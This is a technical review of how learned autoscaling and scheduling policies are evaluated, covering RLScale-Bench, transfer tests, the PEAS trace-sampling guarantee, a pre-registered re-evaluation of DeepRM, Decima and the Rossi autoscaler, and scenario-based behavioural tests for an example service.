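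The SLO violations are harder to check. Under the stated latency formula, a single replica serving 300 requests a minute, the highest rate in any traffic shape, would respond within 466 milliseconds and meet the SLO. The violations must therefore come from an extra overload term, which the paper mentions without giving its form.

Several of the conclusions also conflict with the table. Zhang and colleagues write in the abstract that the HPA trails the best learned policies on flash traffic, but the HPA had the fewest violations of any controller on that traffic. They kept this claim in the third version of the paper, from June 2026, and repeat it in the abstract on the ICML site.

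They also conclude that algorithms with discrete actions beat those with continuous actions by one to two orders of magnitude, but TD3 and DDPG account for the whole gap. PPO, A2C and DQN choose directly among five actions, from removing two replicas to adding two. SAC, TD3 and DDPG produce a number between −1 and 1, which a small program sorts into five bins. Despite its continuous actions, SAC had the fewest violations of all the trained policies, or tied for the fewest, on every traffic shape. This also weakens the finding that no algorithm stays best as the traffic changes, at least for violations, although SAC used more replicas than PPO to achieve it.

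PPO did only slightly worse on bursty traffic (13.7 violations) than on the shape it was trained on (12.6), although the paper presents its results on bursty and flash traffic as a failure to extrapolate. The HPA, which has no training traffic, went from 10.8 violations to 30.0, so the bursty shape is harder for a reactive controller. Separating difficulty from unfamiliarity would take one more run, with a PPO policy trained on bursty traffic. *BatchBench* (2026), a proposed benchmark for batch computing, predicts that learned policies will lose much of their advantage on held-out workloads, DQN more than PPO, but the RLScale-Bench results neither confirm nor refute this.

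The new shapes also differ less from the training traffic than they seem to. Only the bursty traffic exceeds 250 requests a minute, the maximum in training. The benchmark therefore tests unfamiliar timing, but not a campaign that brings 800 requests a minute.

The four working algorithms used more replicas than this HPA on every traffic shape and had fewer violations on bursty traffic. This comparison doesn't show whether they would also beat an HPA with a lower CPU target.

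### The cheapest policy in the table

DDPG has the lowest cost in every column because it ended up running a single replica with every seed. That is a good policy on constant traffic, since one replica can just about serve 100 requests a minute. It costs half as much as the HPA there and has only 0.9 violations. A team that tested only on constant traffic would choose it, but on the ramp it has more violations than any other controller.

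A comparison therefore has to include both cost and violations. DDPG ranks first on cost, and a ranking by violations alone would favour a policy that always runs ten replicas. Zhang and colleagues call the HPA the cheapest controller because they exclude policies with 100 or more violations.

DDPG's collapse does not prove that "cost minimization without SLO awareness is not a viable strategy", as the paper claims, because DDPG trained on the same reward as the others, which penalises one step in violation of the SLO as much as 100 replica-steps. On the training traffic, DDPG ran about 1.9 fewer replicas than the HPA, which reduced its penalty by 0.019 per step, but it had 781 more violations, which added 781. The reduction would outweigh the violations only if the test had lasted more than 40,000 steps, about a week of 15-second decisions. The collapsed policy scored far below the HPA on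 this reward, so the collapse came from failed optimisation rather than a misspecified reward.

The bins are a plausible cause. DDPG improves its policy by following the slope of the critic's estimate as the action changes. Outputs of −0.9 and −0.7 both mean "remove two replicas", so the true slope between them is zero. An output stuck in the lowest bin removes replicas until one is left. SAC used the same bins and did well, perhaps because it deliberately randomises its actions and so keeps trying neighbouring bins. The researchers add that 50,000 steps may have been too few for DDPG, but they did not test longer training.

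### Why one seed is not enough

The average over seeds is misleading for TD3, a close relative of DDPG. TD3's mean cost corresponds to almost five replicas, which could be mistaken for the result of a cautious policy. On every shape, its violations are almost exactly three-fifths of DDPG's. That ratio, together with the cost and the spread, fits three seeds that collapsed to one replica and two that ran about ten, the maximum, all the time, in which case no seed produced a policy that ran five. The paper says some seeds learned functional policies, but a controller that always runs the maximum has not learned to scale.

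With a single seed, the researchers would have found either a policy that never adds capacity or one that never removes it. An interval expresses how far the average might move with other seeds. For five seeds, the usual 95% interval is

mean ± 2.78 × standard deviation / √5

where 2.78 comes from Student's t-distribution, which allows for estimating the spread from so few runs. Applying this to the published figures gives the following, with negative limits cut off at zero.

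| Result | Mean | 95% interval | HPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, violations on bursty traffic | 13.7 | 6.7 to 20.7 | 30.0 |
| SAC, violations on bursty traffic | 8.1 | 0 to 17.4 | 30.0 |
| DQN, violations on bursty traffic | 17.4 | 3.6 to 31.2 | 30.0 |
| PPO, violations on flash traffic | 19.1 | 0 to 41.2 | 15.0 |
| PPO, cost on bursty traffic | 3.1 | 2.2 to 4.0 | 2.5 |

PPO's advantage over the HPA on bursty traffic is larger than variation between seeds can explain. On flash traffic, the data cannot show which is better. The 24% extra cost is uncertain, since the interval runs from 11% less than the HPA to 59% more. These intervals assume roughly bell-shaped variation, which is doubtful for counts near zero and false for TD3.

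The five seeds also show only how results vary with training. DDPG's one-replica policy had the same number of violations with every seed, which would be a strange coincidence unless the test traffic was the same each time. The comparison on bursty traffic may therefore rest on a single set of bursts. Testers who want to generalise to other bursts need many bursty traces, not just more seeds.

An average over five seeds measures the training procedure, but operators deploy a single policy. If a team trains five policies and keeps the best, it should choose that policy on validation traffic, then test it on traffic not used to choose it.

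### A different service

In *Can Reinforcement Learning be Generalized for Efficient Auto-Scaling in Containerized Clouds?*, Santos, Reppas and colleagues trained PPO policies on Redis Cluster, a database with two components, and tested them, without further training, on Online Boutique, a demonstration web shop with eleven. An ordinary network takes a fixed number of inputs, so they used Deep Sets, a design that processes each component with the same small network and adds up the results. They trained one policy for each of five weightings of cost, latency and CPU use, and the table shows four of them.

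| Trained to favour | Replicas, database | Latency, database | Replicas, shop | Latency, shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost only | 3.6 | 33 ms | 35.7 | 1,030 ms |
| Latency only | 7.4 | 4 ms | 46.6 | 1,045 ms |
| A mix, mostly cost | 5.7 | 3 ms | 47.6 | 1,037 ms |
| A mix, mostly latency | 6.8 | 3 ms | 46.6 | 1,045 ms |

On the database, the policy trained for latency used more replicas to answer faster. On the shop, it ran 31% more replicas than the policy trained for cost and was no faster. The policy trained for a mix that favours cost ran slightly more replicas than the one trained for a mix that favours latency. The network design succeeded in letting the policies run on an application with a different number of components, but most of the differences in their aims did not carry over.

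The shop test is weak evidence of robustness, although Santos and colleagues call the performance acceptable and take it as a sign that the policy is robust. Two older policies trained on the shop itself ran 54 and 64 replicas, with latencies of 1,035 and 1,026 milliseconds. Latency varied by about 2% between 36 and 64 replicas, so even a poor policy might have matched the others. A run with the minimum of eleven replicas would have settled this, but the study included neither that nor an HPA for comparison.

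The rewards are also an unreliable guide to how well a policy transfers to a new application. The latency-trained policy's reward fell from 24.6 on the database to 16.3 on the shop, but the reward depends on latency as a fraction of a limit, which is 250 milliseconds for the database and 3 seconds for the shop. If the shop took about a second under every policy, every policy would score close to 16 on it.

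### Later windows of the same trace

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *(Near-)Pareto-Optimal Synthesized OS-Level Scheduling for Serverless Systems*, tested learned policies on time windows held out from training. These policies decide which processor core runs each serverless function and when to interrupt it, so they are not autoscalers, but the data problem is the same. The researchers trained them on two minutes of Microsoft Azure traffic from midnight on the first day and tested them on traffic from midnight on the second day, noon on the first and an evening on the tenth. They then repeated those arrivals with a mixture of function types. They set the reward weights and thresholds using only the training window and left them unchanged for the tests, which prevents the test data from influencing the policies through repeated tuning.

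They trained one policy for low latency (the wait before a function starts) and one for low runtime (the time from start to finish), and tuned a third as a compromise. The table compares each with an existing scheduler of the same kind, using the second day's arrivals and a mix of functions. The figures are totals over 8,627 function calls.

| Scheduler | Total latency (s) | Total runtime (s) |
|---|---|---|
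| CFS, long the Linux default | 173 | 209,279 |
| Learned, for latency | 14,524 | 308,601 |
| Hybrid, a published compromise | 219,258 | 152,015 |
| Learned compromise | 194,694 | 143,681 |
| FIFO, first come, first served | 631,506 | 75,814 |
| Learned, for runtime | 657,675 | 69,184 |

In all three tests on mixed traffic, which the policies were not trained on, the learned compromise beat Hybrid on both measures and the runtime policy had a lower total runtime than FIFO. The latency policy did worse than CFS on both measures each time. In one of these tests, its average wait was 1.7 seconds, compared with 0.02 seconds for CFS.

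Zhao and colleagues conclude that all three policies stayed in their intended regions, and they acknowledge that the latency policy does not match CFS. This standard is lenient, since a policy with 84 times the latency of CFS counts as a low-latency scheduler because others are slower. The paper charts the separate latency and runtime distributions only for midnight on the second day, the window most like the training data. It has no matching table of totals for the training window, so it is unclear whether the latency policy generalised badly or was never good.

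The test windows also have loads close to that of the training window. The second-day window has 4% more calls, and the tenth-day window has about 10% more per minute. The tests show that the policies tolerate another sample of Azure traffic at a similar load. The intervals around the training curves are also too narrow, because the researchers multiplied the standard error by 1.96, the value for large samples, instead of 2.78, the value for five runs.

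### PEAS and its guarantee

All these tests use a handful of traces. In *PEAS*, Papadopoulos, Ali-Eldin and colleagues observe that most published autoscalers had been tested on fewer than three real traces, and they ask how many are needed to support a general claim. They ran six autoscalers in a simulator on 796 traces from Wikipedia and its sister projects. Each trace covers one project in one language, and many are nearly six years long. The measures they recorded included each autoscaler's largest shortage and largest excess of servers on each trace.

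In its simplest form, their method takes the worst result over all N traces as a bound and asks how often a new trace will exceed it. Consider the level that exactly a share ε of all possible traces would exceed. The bound can lie below that level only if every one of the N sampled traces happened to come from the other 1 − ε. For independent random draws, the probability of that is

(1 − ε)^N

With 796 traces and ε = 1%, this is 0.99^796, or about 0.0003. The testers can therefore be 99.97% confident that at most 1% of new traces will exceed the bound. The argument does not depend on how the autoscaler works or what the traffic looks like, so it also applies to a neural network.

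A policy that fails on 1% of traces would pass all six tests with probability 0.99^6 = 0.94, so six passes are almost no evidence against a 1% failure rate. At 95% confidence, they rule out only failure rates above about 40%, and only if the six traces are a random sample.

Papadopoulos and colleagues use a more general version, which lets testers discard a few of the worst traces so that one freak event does not set the bound. They discard seven of the 796 and accept a failure share of 5%, which leaves at most a one in ten billion chance that the guarantee is wrong. If they had discarded none and accepted a one in a million chance of a wrong guarantee, 270 traces would have been enough.

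The table gives the bounds for two of the three set-ups, expressed as the largest shortage and the largest excess of servers. In the first set-up, the service drops delayed requests. In the second, requests queue and some take up to an hour.

| Autoscaler | Requests dropped | Requests queued |
|---|---|---|
| Hist (2008) | 17 / 16 | 76 / 62 |
| React (2009) | 20 / 78 | 9 / 51 |
| Reg (2011) | 12 / 16 | 4,240 / 5,080 |
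| Adapt (2012) | 13 / 4 | 14 / 86 |
| AGILE (2013) | 24 / 17 | 2,490 / 514 |
| PLBS (2014) | 20 / 20 | no limit |

React, which follows the load, has by far the largest excess in the first set-up and the smallest shortage in the second. The newer designs are no better overall than the older ones. Running many tests also exposed faults that a few traces might have missed. After some abrupt changes in load, AGILE predicted negative traffic, and the researchers had to add a check that discards these forecasts.

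Each bound holds separately, so up to 5% of new traces may exceed the shortage bound and another 5% may exceed the excess bound. As many as 10% may therefore exceed one or the other.

### Why the guarantee does not cover new kinds of traffic

The calculation assumes that the tested traces and the future ones are independent draws from the same pool. Papadopoulos and colleagues chose mostly long-running projects and projects with heavy traffic, rather than sampling at random. The traces also cover the same years, so one news event can show up in many languages at once. P-values close to zero are evidence that a correlation exists, though the researchers cite them to support their claim that the traces are practically uncorrelated. Most of the correlations are small, but the one between the German and Spanish Wikipedias is above 0.7. The 796 traces therefore carry less information than 796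 independent ones would.

Even with perfect sampling, the guarantee would apply only to another Wikimedia project in the same period, not to a web shop or to the same projects after a change in how people use them. The researchers limit their results to workloads similar to theirs. The data also contain only hourly totals, which hide bursts of a few minutes.

Suppose a team tests the example service's policy on 796 randomly chosen past days, and the policy meets its SLO on all of them. If the company has never run a midnight sales campaign, none of those days contains one, so a policy that fails during every campaign would still pass every test. If the company then starts running campaigns on one night in ten, that policy will fail on 10% of days. The guarantee of at most 1% doesn't cover this case because the formula applies only to days drawn from the same pool as the tests.

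Random sampling can also miss rare events that the pool contains. If one past day in a thousand had a campaign, the chance that 796 random days include none is 0.999^796, or 45%. Sampling more days reduces this chance, but slowly. Deliberately testing a campaign takes one run, and the result applies directly to that campaign rather than as a probability.

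## Re-evaluations with delayed metrics, heavier workloads and stronger baselines

Late or inaccurate measurements, and requests that take far longer than usual, can disrupt a scaling policy just as unfamiliar traffic can. In June 2026, Khilji and colleagues simulated these disturbances on three well-known learned systems. Companies rarely use such systems, and a common explanation is that learned policies cope worse with production conditions than simple rules do. To test this explanation, the researchers made nine predictions that the learned policies would cope worse, and seven failed. Most of the failures revealed more about the baselines and the test procedure than about the learned policies.

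### Three systems and three disturbances

Only one of the three systems is an autoscaler. It comes from *Horizontal and vertical scaling of container-based applications using reinforcement learning* (Rossi, Nardelli and Cardellini, 2019) and is designed to change both the number of replicas and each replica's share of a processor. DeepRM and Decima are schedulers, which decide what waiting work to start next on a fixed set of machines. DeepRM (2016) fits jobs into the available processor capacity and memory. *Learning Scheduling Algorithms for Data Processing Clusters* (Mao, Schwarzkopf and colleagues, 2018) introduced Decima, which handles data-processing jobs whose stages depend on one another.

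Each system uses its own measure, and lower is better for all three. The Rossi autoscaler uses a weighted cost, and Decima uses the average time to complete a job. DeepRM uses the average slowdown, which is a job's total time divided by the time it would need without waiting.

In the delay tests, the policy and its baseline both worked from old measurements. Khilji and colleagues chose a delay of 10 seconds, based on the 95th percentile of delays in Google's Borg. Decima's simulator has its own delay scale, which they set to 1.0, the top of its calibrated range.

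In the heavy-tail tests, a few pieces of work took very long. For DeepRM and the Rossi autoscaler, the researchers replaced exponentially distributed service times with a Pareto distribution, under which

chance that a task takes longer than x = (m / x)^1.5

where m is the shortest possible time and the average is 3m. If the average request takes 100 milliseconds, about 1 in 164 takes longer than a second. With an exponential distribution and the same average, it would be about 1 in 22,000. For Decima, they shifted the mix of jobs towards the sizes in Alibaba's production records.

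In the corruption tests, only the learned policy received false readings. For the two neural networks, the researchers used the fast gradient sign method. It calculates whether raising or lowering each input would push the network away from its preferred action, then moves every input by a small fixed amount in that direction. The Rossi autoscaler uses a lookup table, which has no gradient, so the researchers moved its readings into a neighbouring row.

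### Predictions written down in advance

Before any run with a disturbance, Khilji and colleagues wrote down each prediction and the baseline, measure, disturbance size and statistical test they would use to judge it. This practice, called pre-registration, prevents researchers from trying many settings and reporting only the one that suits them.

Each test had 30 paired runs, in which the learned policy and its baseline handled the same jobs or the same stretch of traffic. Suppose the policy's costs on three stretches are 100, 300 and 500 units, and the baseline's are 110, 312 and 509. The costs vary by hundreds, but the differences are 10, 12 and 9, so pairing makes even a small advantage visible. If the two controllers were equally good, each difference would be as likely to be negative as positive. The researchers therefore randomly flipped the signs of the differences 100,000 times and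 counted how often the average was at least as large as the observed one.

Nine such tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, would produce at least one false alarm 37% of the time if they were independent (1 − 0.95^9). The Holm–Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by multiplying the smallest p-value by nine, the next by eight and so on before comparing them with 5%.

The table shows the average gap between baseline and learned policy. Positive numbers favour the learned policy.

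| Disturbance | DeepRM (slowdown) | Decima (job time) | Rossi (cost) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +24.5 | +3.0% | −85.8 |
| Delay | +195.7 | +716,396 | +965.1 |
| Heavy tails | +91.8 | +8,044 | −106.0 |
| Corrupted inputs | +23.6 | +2,001 | −91.0 |

Only the predictions for the Rossi autoscaler under heavy tails and corrupted inputs came true. However, each prediction was judged by whether the learned policy or its baseline performed better under the disturbance, not by which one the disturbance had harmed more. The Rossi autoscaler was already 85.8 units behind in undisturbed runs, and corrupted inputs widened the gap by only 5.2. DeepRM's lead shrank slightly under corruption, from 24.5 to 23.6, but the prediction counts as failed because DeepRM stayed ahead. A failed prediction does not prove that a learned policy is robust, since the policy can stay ahead simply because its baseline performs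 much worse under the disturbance.

### How a lead of 965 became a lead of 23

Under delay, most of the Rossi autoscaler's lead comes from the baseline's collapse. *Autonomic Container Elasticity through Reinforcement Learning* (Rossi, 2018) describes an earlier version of the policy, which represents its situation by the number of replicas, their CPU use to the nearest 10% and the processor share each one has. It estimates the long-term cost of each action in each situation and normally takes the action with the lowest estimate. In the version that Khilji and colleagues tested, the cost gives a weight of 0.90 to a missed response-time target, 0.09 to capacity and 0.01 to any reconfiguration. If each step that misses the target adds the full 0.90, a lead of 965 units is equivalent to about 1,070 such steps.

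The simulator comes with a simple threshold rule, but Rossi and colleagues compared their policy only with fixed deployments and other learned variants. Khilji and colleagues ran the threshold rule and found that it beat the learned policy on all 30 undisturbed stretches of traffic. When metrics were delayed by 10 seconds, however, the threshold rule swung between the lowest and highest replica counts, and load repeatedly reached about three times capacity.

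A hypothetical threshold rule shows how this can happen. Every second it adds a replica if CPU use is above 70% and removes one if it is below 40%, within limits of one and ten, and new replicas start instantly. Suppose four replicas are running when demand rises from two replicas' worth of work to three. CPU use is now 75%, and one more replica would be enough. But the readings arrive ten seconds late, so they still show 75% after the first addition, and the rule adds a replica every second until there are ten. When the readings finally show CPU use below 40%, it removes a replica every second until only one is left, with three times as much work as it can handle. Several seconds pass before the readings show the overload, and the cycle starts again. The Kubernetes documentation calls such swings thrashing or flapping. In Khilji and colleagues' tests, the bundled rule remained competitive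 with delays of up to 2 seconds but performed very poorly at 5 seconds or more.

They then wrote a controller that follows the HPA's specification, with a 50% CPU target, the usual 10% tolerance band and the five-minute window for removals. They ran it on the same traffic.

| Condition | Rossi's lead over the threshold rule | Rossi's lead over the HPA-like controller |
|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | −85.8 | −31.6 |
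| Delay of 10 seconds | +965.1 | +23.0 |
| Heavy tails | −106.0 | −52.4 |
| Corrupted inputs | −91.0 | −36.8 |

With delayed metrics, the learned policy still cost less on all 30 stretches, but its advantage was 42 times smaller. The HPA-like controller did better in the other three conditions.

Without delay, the threshold rule's cost was about 54 units lower than the HPA-like controller's, and the difference was nearly the same with heavy tails. A team that had tested only without delay would have had good reason to consider the threshold rule the stronger baseline. Delay hurt the HPA-like controller more than the learned policy, since the controller's cost was 31.6 units lower than the policy's without delay but 23.0 units higher with it. The Rossi autoscaler thus has some advantage under delay, though a much smaller one than the first comparison suggests.

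### The effect of the HPA's settings

Khilji and colleagues repeated the comparison with four CPU targets, each with and without the five-minute window. These are the results with a delay of 10 seconds:

| CPU target | Five-minute window | No window |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | Rossi ahead by 62 | Rossi ahead by 12 |
| 50% | Rossi ahead by 23 | HPA-like ahead |
| 60% | HPA-like ahead | HPA-like ahead |
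| 70% | HPA-like ahead | HPA-like ahead |

The learned policy beat the baseline in three of the eight settings, so which one wins depends on the baseline's configuration. This is a reason to be careful with any comparison that uses a single baseline setting, such as the 70% target in RLScale-Bench, even though Zhang and colleagues name uncalibrated baselines as a gap in the field.

In Khilji and colleagues' grid, removing the window from the HPA-like controller did not bring back the collapse, and at targets of 40% and 50% it lowered the controller's cost under delay. These results cast doubt on their claim that the window, along with the tolerance band, keeps the controller steady.

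The decision interval is a likelier explanation. In the hypothetical case, the HPA formula with a 50% target gives 4 × 75 / 50 = 6 replicas in one step. When the controller decides again 15 seconds later, even a 10-second-old reading includes the two new replicas, so it makes no further change. A rule that decides every second acts many times before its readings show the effect of its first action. The grid did not vary the interval, so this remains a guess, but it would be worth testing because a learned policy that decides every second could have the same problem.

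### Frozen policies and policies that keep learning

The Rossi autoscaler normally continues to learn while it runs. Rossi, in *A Deep Q-learning Scaling Policy for Elastic Application Deployment* (2021), gives the update for the simplest table-based variant. With the settings used there, it is

new estimate = 0.9 × old estimate + 0.1 × (cost just paid + 0.99 × lowest estimate in the next situation)

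Suppose the table estimates the long-term cost of waiting at 10 and of adding a replica at 11. The policy waits, misses its target at a cost of 0.9, and ends up in a situation where the lowest estimate is 20. The estimate for waiting rises to 9 + 0.1 × (0.9 + 19.8) = 11.07, so next time the policy adds a replica, while a frozen copy would keep waiting.

Khilji and colleagues tested two versions of the autoscaler, one that kept learning and one that was frozen. On undisturbed traffic, the learning version cost 204.1 units and the frozen version 608.9. Under delay, the learning version was 965.1 units better than the threshold rule, while the frozen version was 233.7 units worse. The prediction about delay therefore held for only one of the two versions.

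The main results used the learning version, which was the controller Rossi and colleagues had published and which reproduced all six of their published measurements to within 0.36%. This choice is defensible, but it changes what the test measures, because a policy that learns during the test can adapt to the delay, while the HPA-like controller keeps its initial settings. The frozen result is the relevant one for a team that tests a policy and then deploys it without further learning. Many teams would want to do this so that the policy they run is the one they tested.

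Continued learning also complicates the statistics, because the 30 stretches of traffic come from one continuous run and what happens in one can affect the next. Khilji and colleagues found only weak correlation (below 0.25) between neighbouring stretches. They also recalculated the confidence intervals from blocks of five or ten consecutive stretches, and every interval that had excluded zero still did. They could not usefully repeat the sign-flipping test with blocks of ten, because three blocks allow only eight combinations of signs, so the p-value cannot fall below 1/8.

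### Decima: 21% published, 3.0% reproduced

Mao and colleagues reported that Decima cut the average job time by 21% compared with the best of seven baselines, in tests with batches of 20 jobs on a real cluster with 25 worker machines. The best baseline gave each job a share of the machines proportional to T^α, where T is the job's total work. The researchers chose the best α separately for each experiment. An α of 0 gives every job the same share, and the best value was usually around −1, which favours small jobs.

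Khilji and colleagues retrained Decima with the published code and measured an improvement of 3.0%. But that code contains only a simulator and simple baselines, not the tuned baseline. According to *Simulator part of Decima*, the code's introductory page, the developers were still reworking the version for real clusters. The published 21% therefore remains unverified, but it has not been refuted.

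The baseline used for the 3.0% figure also differs from its description. Khilji and colleagues call it static partitioning that never reallocates machines, but the code in *heuristic_agent.py* recalculates an equal share for each unfinished job at every decision. A job can still keep its machines as long as it has work ready for them. The static scheme is in another file, *spark_agent.py*.

An equal split resembles the simple fair scheduler in the original experiments. The tuned baseline beat that scheduler by 11%, and Decima beat the tuned baseline by 21%. Decima's lead over the simple fair scheduler should therefore have been about 1 − 0.89 × 0.79 = 30%, ten times what Khilji and colleagues measured. The job mix, the retraining or the difference between simulator and cluster could each explain part of the gap.

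Decima nevertheless did well in most of the new tests. With the pre-registered disturbances, it beat the equal split every time. Khilji and colleagues then tried a scheduler that always favours the job with the least remaining work, which they expected to be a stronger baseline. Decima beat it by larger margins, both with and without disturbances. Under delay, Decima led this scheduler by 1.8 million units of job time and the equal split by 716,396. With corrupted inputs, the leads were 150,000 and 2,001.

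The scheduler they had expected to be stronger was therefore the weaker of the two. This agrees with the original experiments, in which a shortest-job-first rule lost to fair sharing because it gave single jobs more machines than they could use well. Decima beat both classical schedulers it faced, but neither was the tuned baseline that had come closest to it in 2018. Mao and colleagues published the formula for that baseline, so someone could add it to the simulator.

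### When the size of the disturbance changes the winner

Khilji and colleagues also varied the size of each disturbance, having committed in advance to report any reversal, and they found one. With Decima's delay setting at 0.25 instead of 1.0, the equal split was better by 13,305 units and won 24 of 30 runs. Decima won at every other setting, by up to 1.4 million units. The researchers drew new random delays for each setting, so the results do not form a smooth curve, and they found no rounding error that would explain the reversal. If they had registered 0.25 as their main setting, this prediction would have counted as confirmed.

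The heavy-tail result for Decima is even less certain. Its average lead was 8,044 units, but it won only 16 of 30 runs, and a few runs with very large gaps produced most of that lead. The corrected p-value was 0.033, but the researchers tested only in the direction the data had already taken. A two-sided test gives about 0.066, above the usual 0.05 threshold.

The original experiments had already shown that Decima could do worse than its baseline when the load was heavier than in training. Mao and colleagues trained one version on jobs that arrived every 75 seconds on average and tested it on jobs that arrived every 45 seconds. Its average job time was 104.8 seconds, compared with 91.2 for the tuned baseline. A version trained at the faster rate averaged 65.4 seconds. Training on a mixture of arrival rates reduced the average to 82.3 seconds, and giving the policy the current rate as an input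 reduced it further to 76.6.

### Most decisions changed, but the total did not

Corrupting DeepRM's inputs produced the study's oddest result. The policy's preferred action changed in 69.8% of situations, but its lead over Tetris*, a rule for packing jobs onto machines, fell by only 0.9. The other policies showed the same pattern less strongly. The Rossi autoscaler acted differently on 20.9% of steps and performed 5.2 units worse.

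One possible explanation is that a scheduler often has several about equally good choices, so a changed decision does little harm. Khilji and colleagues tested this by training DeepRM with only three waiting jobs to choose from instead of ten. If spare choices protected the policy, corruption should have done more damage with three jobs, but they detected no increase. Training failed with a single job to choose from, so they could not use that version to test the explanation.

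The attack may also be less severe than it looks, because the method picks the errors that most disturb the policy's choice, not those that most harm the service. In the example service, removing a replica at three in the morning may do no harm, whereas the same mistake just before a spike produces a long queue. An attacker who waited for that moment could do much more damage while changing very few decisions. At a corruption level four times as high, one DeepRM run never finished. The researchers left that level out of their results and reported it separately as a non-completion. This was the right choice, because a run that never ends has no final score to average.

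Total cost can also hide a large difference in behaviour when traffic is undisturbed. On such traffic, the Rossi autoscaler made about 1,500 reconfigurations per stretch, compared with 56 for the threshold rule. At a weight of 0.01 each, the extra changes add only about 14 units to the cost. The threshold rule had the lower total at every weight Khilji and colleagues tried, and its lead grew from 99 units to 487 when they raised the weight to 0.30. (Their tables give 85.8, not 99, for the same comparison.)

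This tendency was already visible in 2018, when Rossi reported in slides that the best learning method reconfigured the service in 34% to 47% of steps, and that changing a replica's processor share makes the application unavailable for a time. The reward at that stage gave a reconfiguration a weight of only 0.001, against 0.98 for a missed target.

Khilji and colleagues recommend reporting missed objectives, the number of reconfigurations, overload peaks and the slowest responses separately, so that readers can apply their own weights. For the example service, this would mean listing SLO misses, replica-minutes, changes per hour and the longest queue next to the return. Recording how many decisions a disturbance changed, and when, would also be useful. A policy that makes the wrong choice in 70% of situations needs investigation even if its total return looks normal.

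### Simulation and the choice of systems

The test procedure itself can have a large effect on the results. Under delay, DeepRM and Tetris* both acted on outdated information, so the actions they chose were sometimes no longer possible. The test program then did nothing for that step, which happened to Tetris* on 68.6% of the disturbed steps. When Khilji and colleagues changed the program to start the first job that fitted instead, DeepRM stayed ahead, but its lead shrank by 63%. Most of the original lead therefore came from the do-nothing rule, which no real scheduler would need to follow.

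All of these tests ran in simulators, which leave out very short bursts, irregular timing and hardware contention. Khilji and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that a comparison between two controllers on the same simulated traffic holds despite these omissions. That claim is too strong, because the ranking could change if a reconfiguration disrupts a real service more than the simulator assumes. A controller that makes 1,500 reconfigurations would then be affected far more than one that makes 56. Measuring such effects requires tests on running clusters.

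The choice of systems also limits the conclusions. DeepRM and Decima share some designers, and all three systems date from 2016 to 2019, so the results may not carry over to newer autoscalers. The designers do not appear to have published a reply. Khilji and colleagues attribute the weak baselines to publication incentives that reward improvements on convenient benchmarks. This is plausible, but they did not measure incentives, and three systems are a small basis for a claim about a whole field. Their evidence better supports the narrower point that readers should ask, when a learned autoscaler reportedly beats its baseline, which baseline was used, what its settings were, and whether the policy was still learning during the test.

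## Scenario tests and checks of single decisions

Two policies can have similar total costs and still act very differently, as with the Rossi autoscaler, which made 1,500 reconfigurations per stretch of traffic. To find out whether a policy acts as its designers intended, engineers have to look at what it does in particular situations. In a behavioural test, they choose a situation, state what the policy should do there, and then check whether it does. For small neural networks, they can use mathematical tools to check every situation in a range.

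### Three kinds of behavioural test

Software engineers have long tested programs by checking their outputs without looking at the code. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, adapted the practice to language models and sorted the tests into three kinds:

- A minimum functionality test uses simple cases with a known answer. A model that rates sentiment should not call "The food is not poor" negative.
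- An invariance test changes something that should not matter, such as the city named in a complaint, and requires the same answer.
- A directional test makes a change whose effect has a known direction. Adding "You are lame" to a message should not make its rating more positive.

Google's commercial sentiment service failed 20.8% of the tests that swapped locations and 34.6% of those that added a negative phrase. RoBERTa, a research model, had 94.8% accuracy on a standard benchmark but failed 54.8% of the tests in which a writer asks whether something was good or bad and answers no. A model can therefore score well on a benchmark and still lack a basic ability. The question-and-answer sentences came from templates, and the other two tests altered real tweets to airlines. All three tests probe particular weaknesses, so these rates don't estimate how often the models fail on ordinary messages.

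Invariance and directional tests suit autoscalers because they don't need the correct replica count for every moment of a recorded day. Nobody can label those counts, since each depends on traffic still to come. For these tests, an engineer only has to state a rule, such as that 20% more traffic should not lead the policy to order fewer replicas.

Sorting tests into kinds also seems to help people think of them. In a user study by Ribeiro and colleagues, practitioners who used the method wrote about twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as those who did not.

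### An audit of the example service

The audit below is an illustration that uses invented traffic, and its thresholds would differ for another service. As before, the example service runs 1 to 10 replicas, each able to serve 100 requests a minute. The policy decides every 15 seconds and can add or remove up to two replicas each time. A new replica is ready after 60 seconds. "Need" is the traffic in requests a minute divided by 100, rounded up.

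| Scenario | Kind | Input | Expected behaviour | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | Minimum | Traffic jumps from 300 to 500 a minute with four replicas running | Add at least two replicas at once | Queue empty within 4 minutes; at most three replicas above need after 15 |
| Ramp | Minimum | Traffic climbs from 100 to 700 over 20 minutes | Add each replica before traffic reaches capacity | No missed SLO; never more than three replicas above need |
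| Flash spike | Minimum | Traffic jumps from 200 to 800 for 3 minutes with three replicas running | Add as fast as permitted, then remove slowly | Queue empty within 5 minutes of the jump; at most five replicas 20 minutes later |
| Long quiet, then spike | Invariance | Six hours at 20 a minute, then 400; repeated with only ten quiet minutes | React the same way in both runs | Queue empty within 5 minutes in both |
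| Missing metrics | Minimum | Traffic of 500 on six replicas; every reading is zero for 2 minutes | Keep all replicas | Never fewer than six replicas during the gap |
| Slow database | Minimum | Traffic of 300 on five replicas; latency rises to 2 seconds, CPU use falls to 20% | Hold steady | Between four and six replicas for 10 minutes |
| Retry storm | Minimum | Traffic of 300 on four replicas; the service fails for a minute and clients resend each failed request twice | Add replicas until the retries clear | SLO met again within 5 minutes of the failure's end |
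| Shifted clock | Invariance | An ordinary day, run once with the correct time and once with a clock six hours slow | Follow the traffic in both runs | At most 20 extra missed steps |
| Noisy readings | Invariance | Steady traffic of 350, with readings that vary by up to 3% | Hold steady | At most two changes an hour |
| More traffic | Directional | 1,000 recorded situations, each repeated with 20% more traffic | Order at least as many replicas | At most 10 reversals |

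The pass conditions must allow for delays that no policy can avoid. In the flash spike, traffic exceeds capacity by 500 requests a minute. The first decision may come 15 seconds after the jump, in which case no new replica is ready for 75 seconds and 625 requests queue up. Even if the policy then adds two replicas at every decision until it reaches ten, the queue peaks at 725 requests and clears about 3 minutes 40 seconds after the jump. A condition that allowed no SLO misses would fail every policy that starts with three replicas. In the ramp, by contrast, traffic grows by only 38 requests a minute during the longest wait for a replica, so a policy that keeps slightly more spare capacity than that never misses the SLO.

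Missing metrics deserve a scenario because they can cause damage quickly. A policy that treats the resulting zeros as real measurements can go from six replicas to one in three decisions, or 45 seconds, while 500 users a minute keep arriving.

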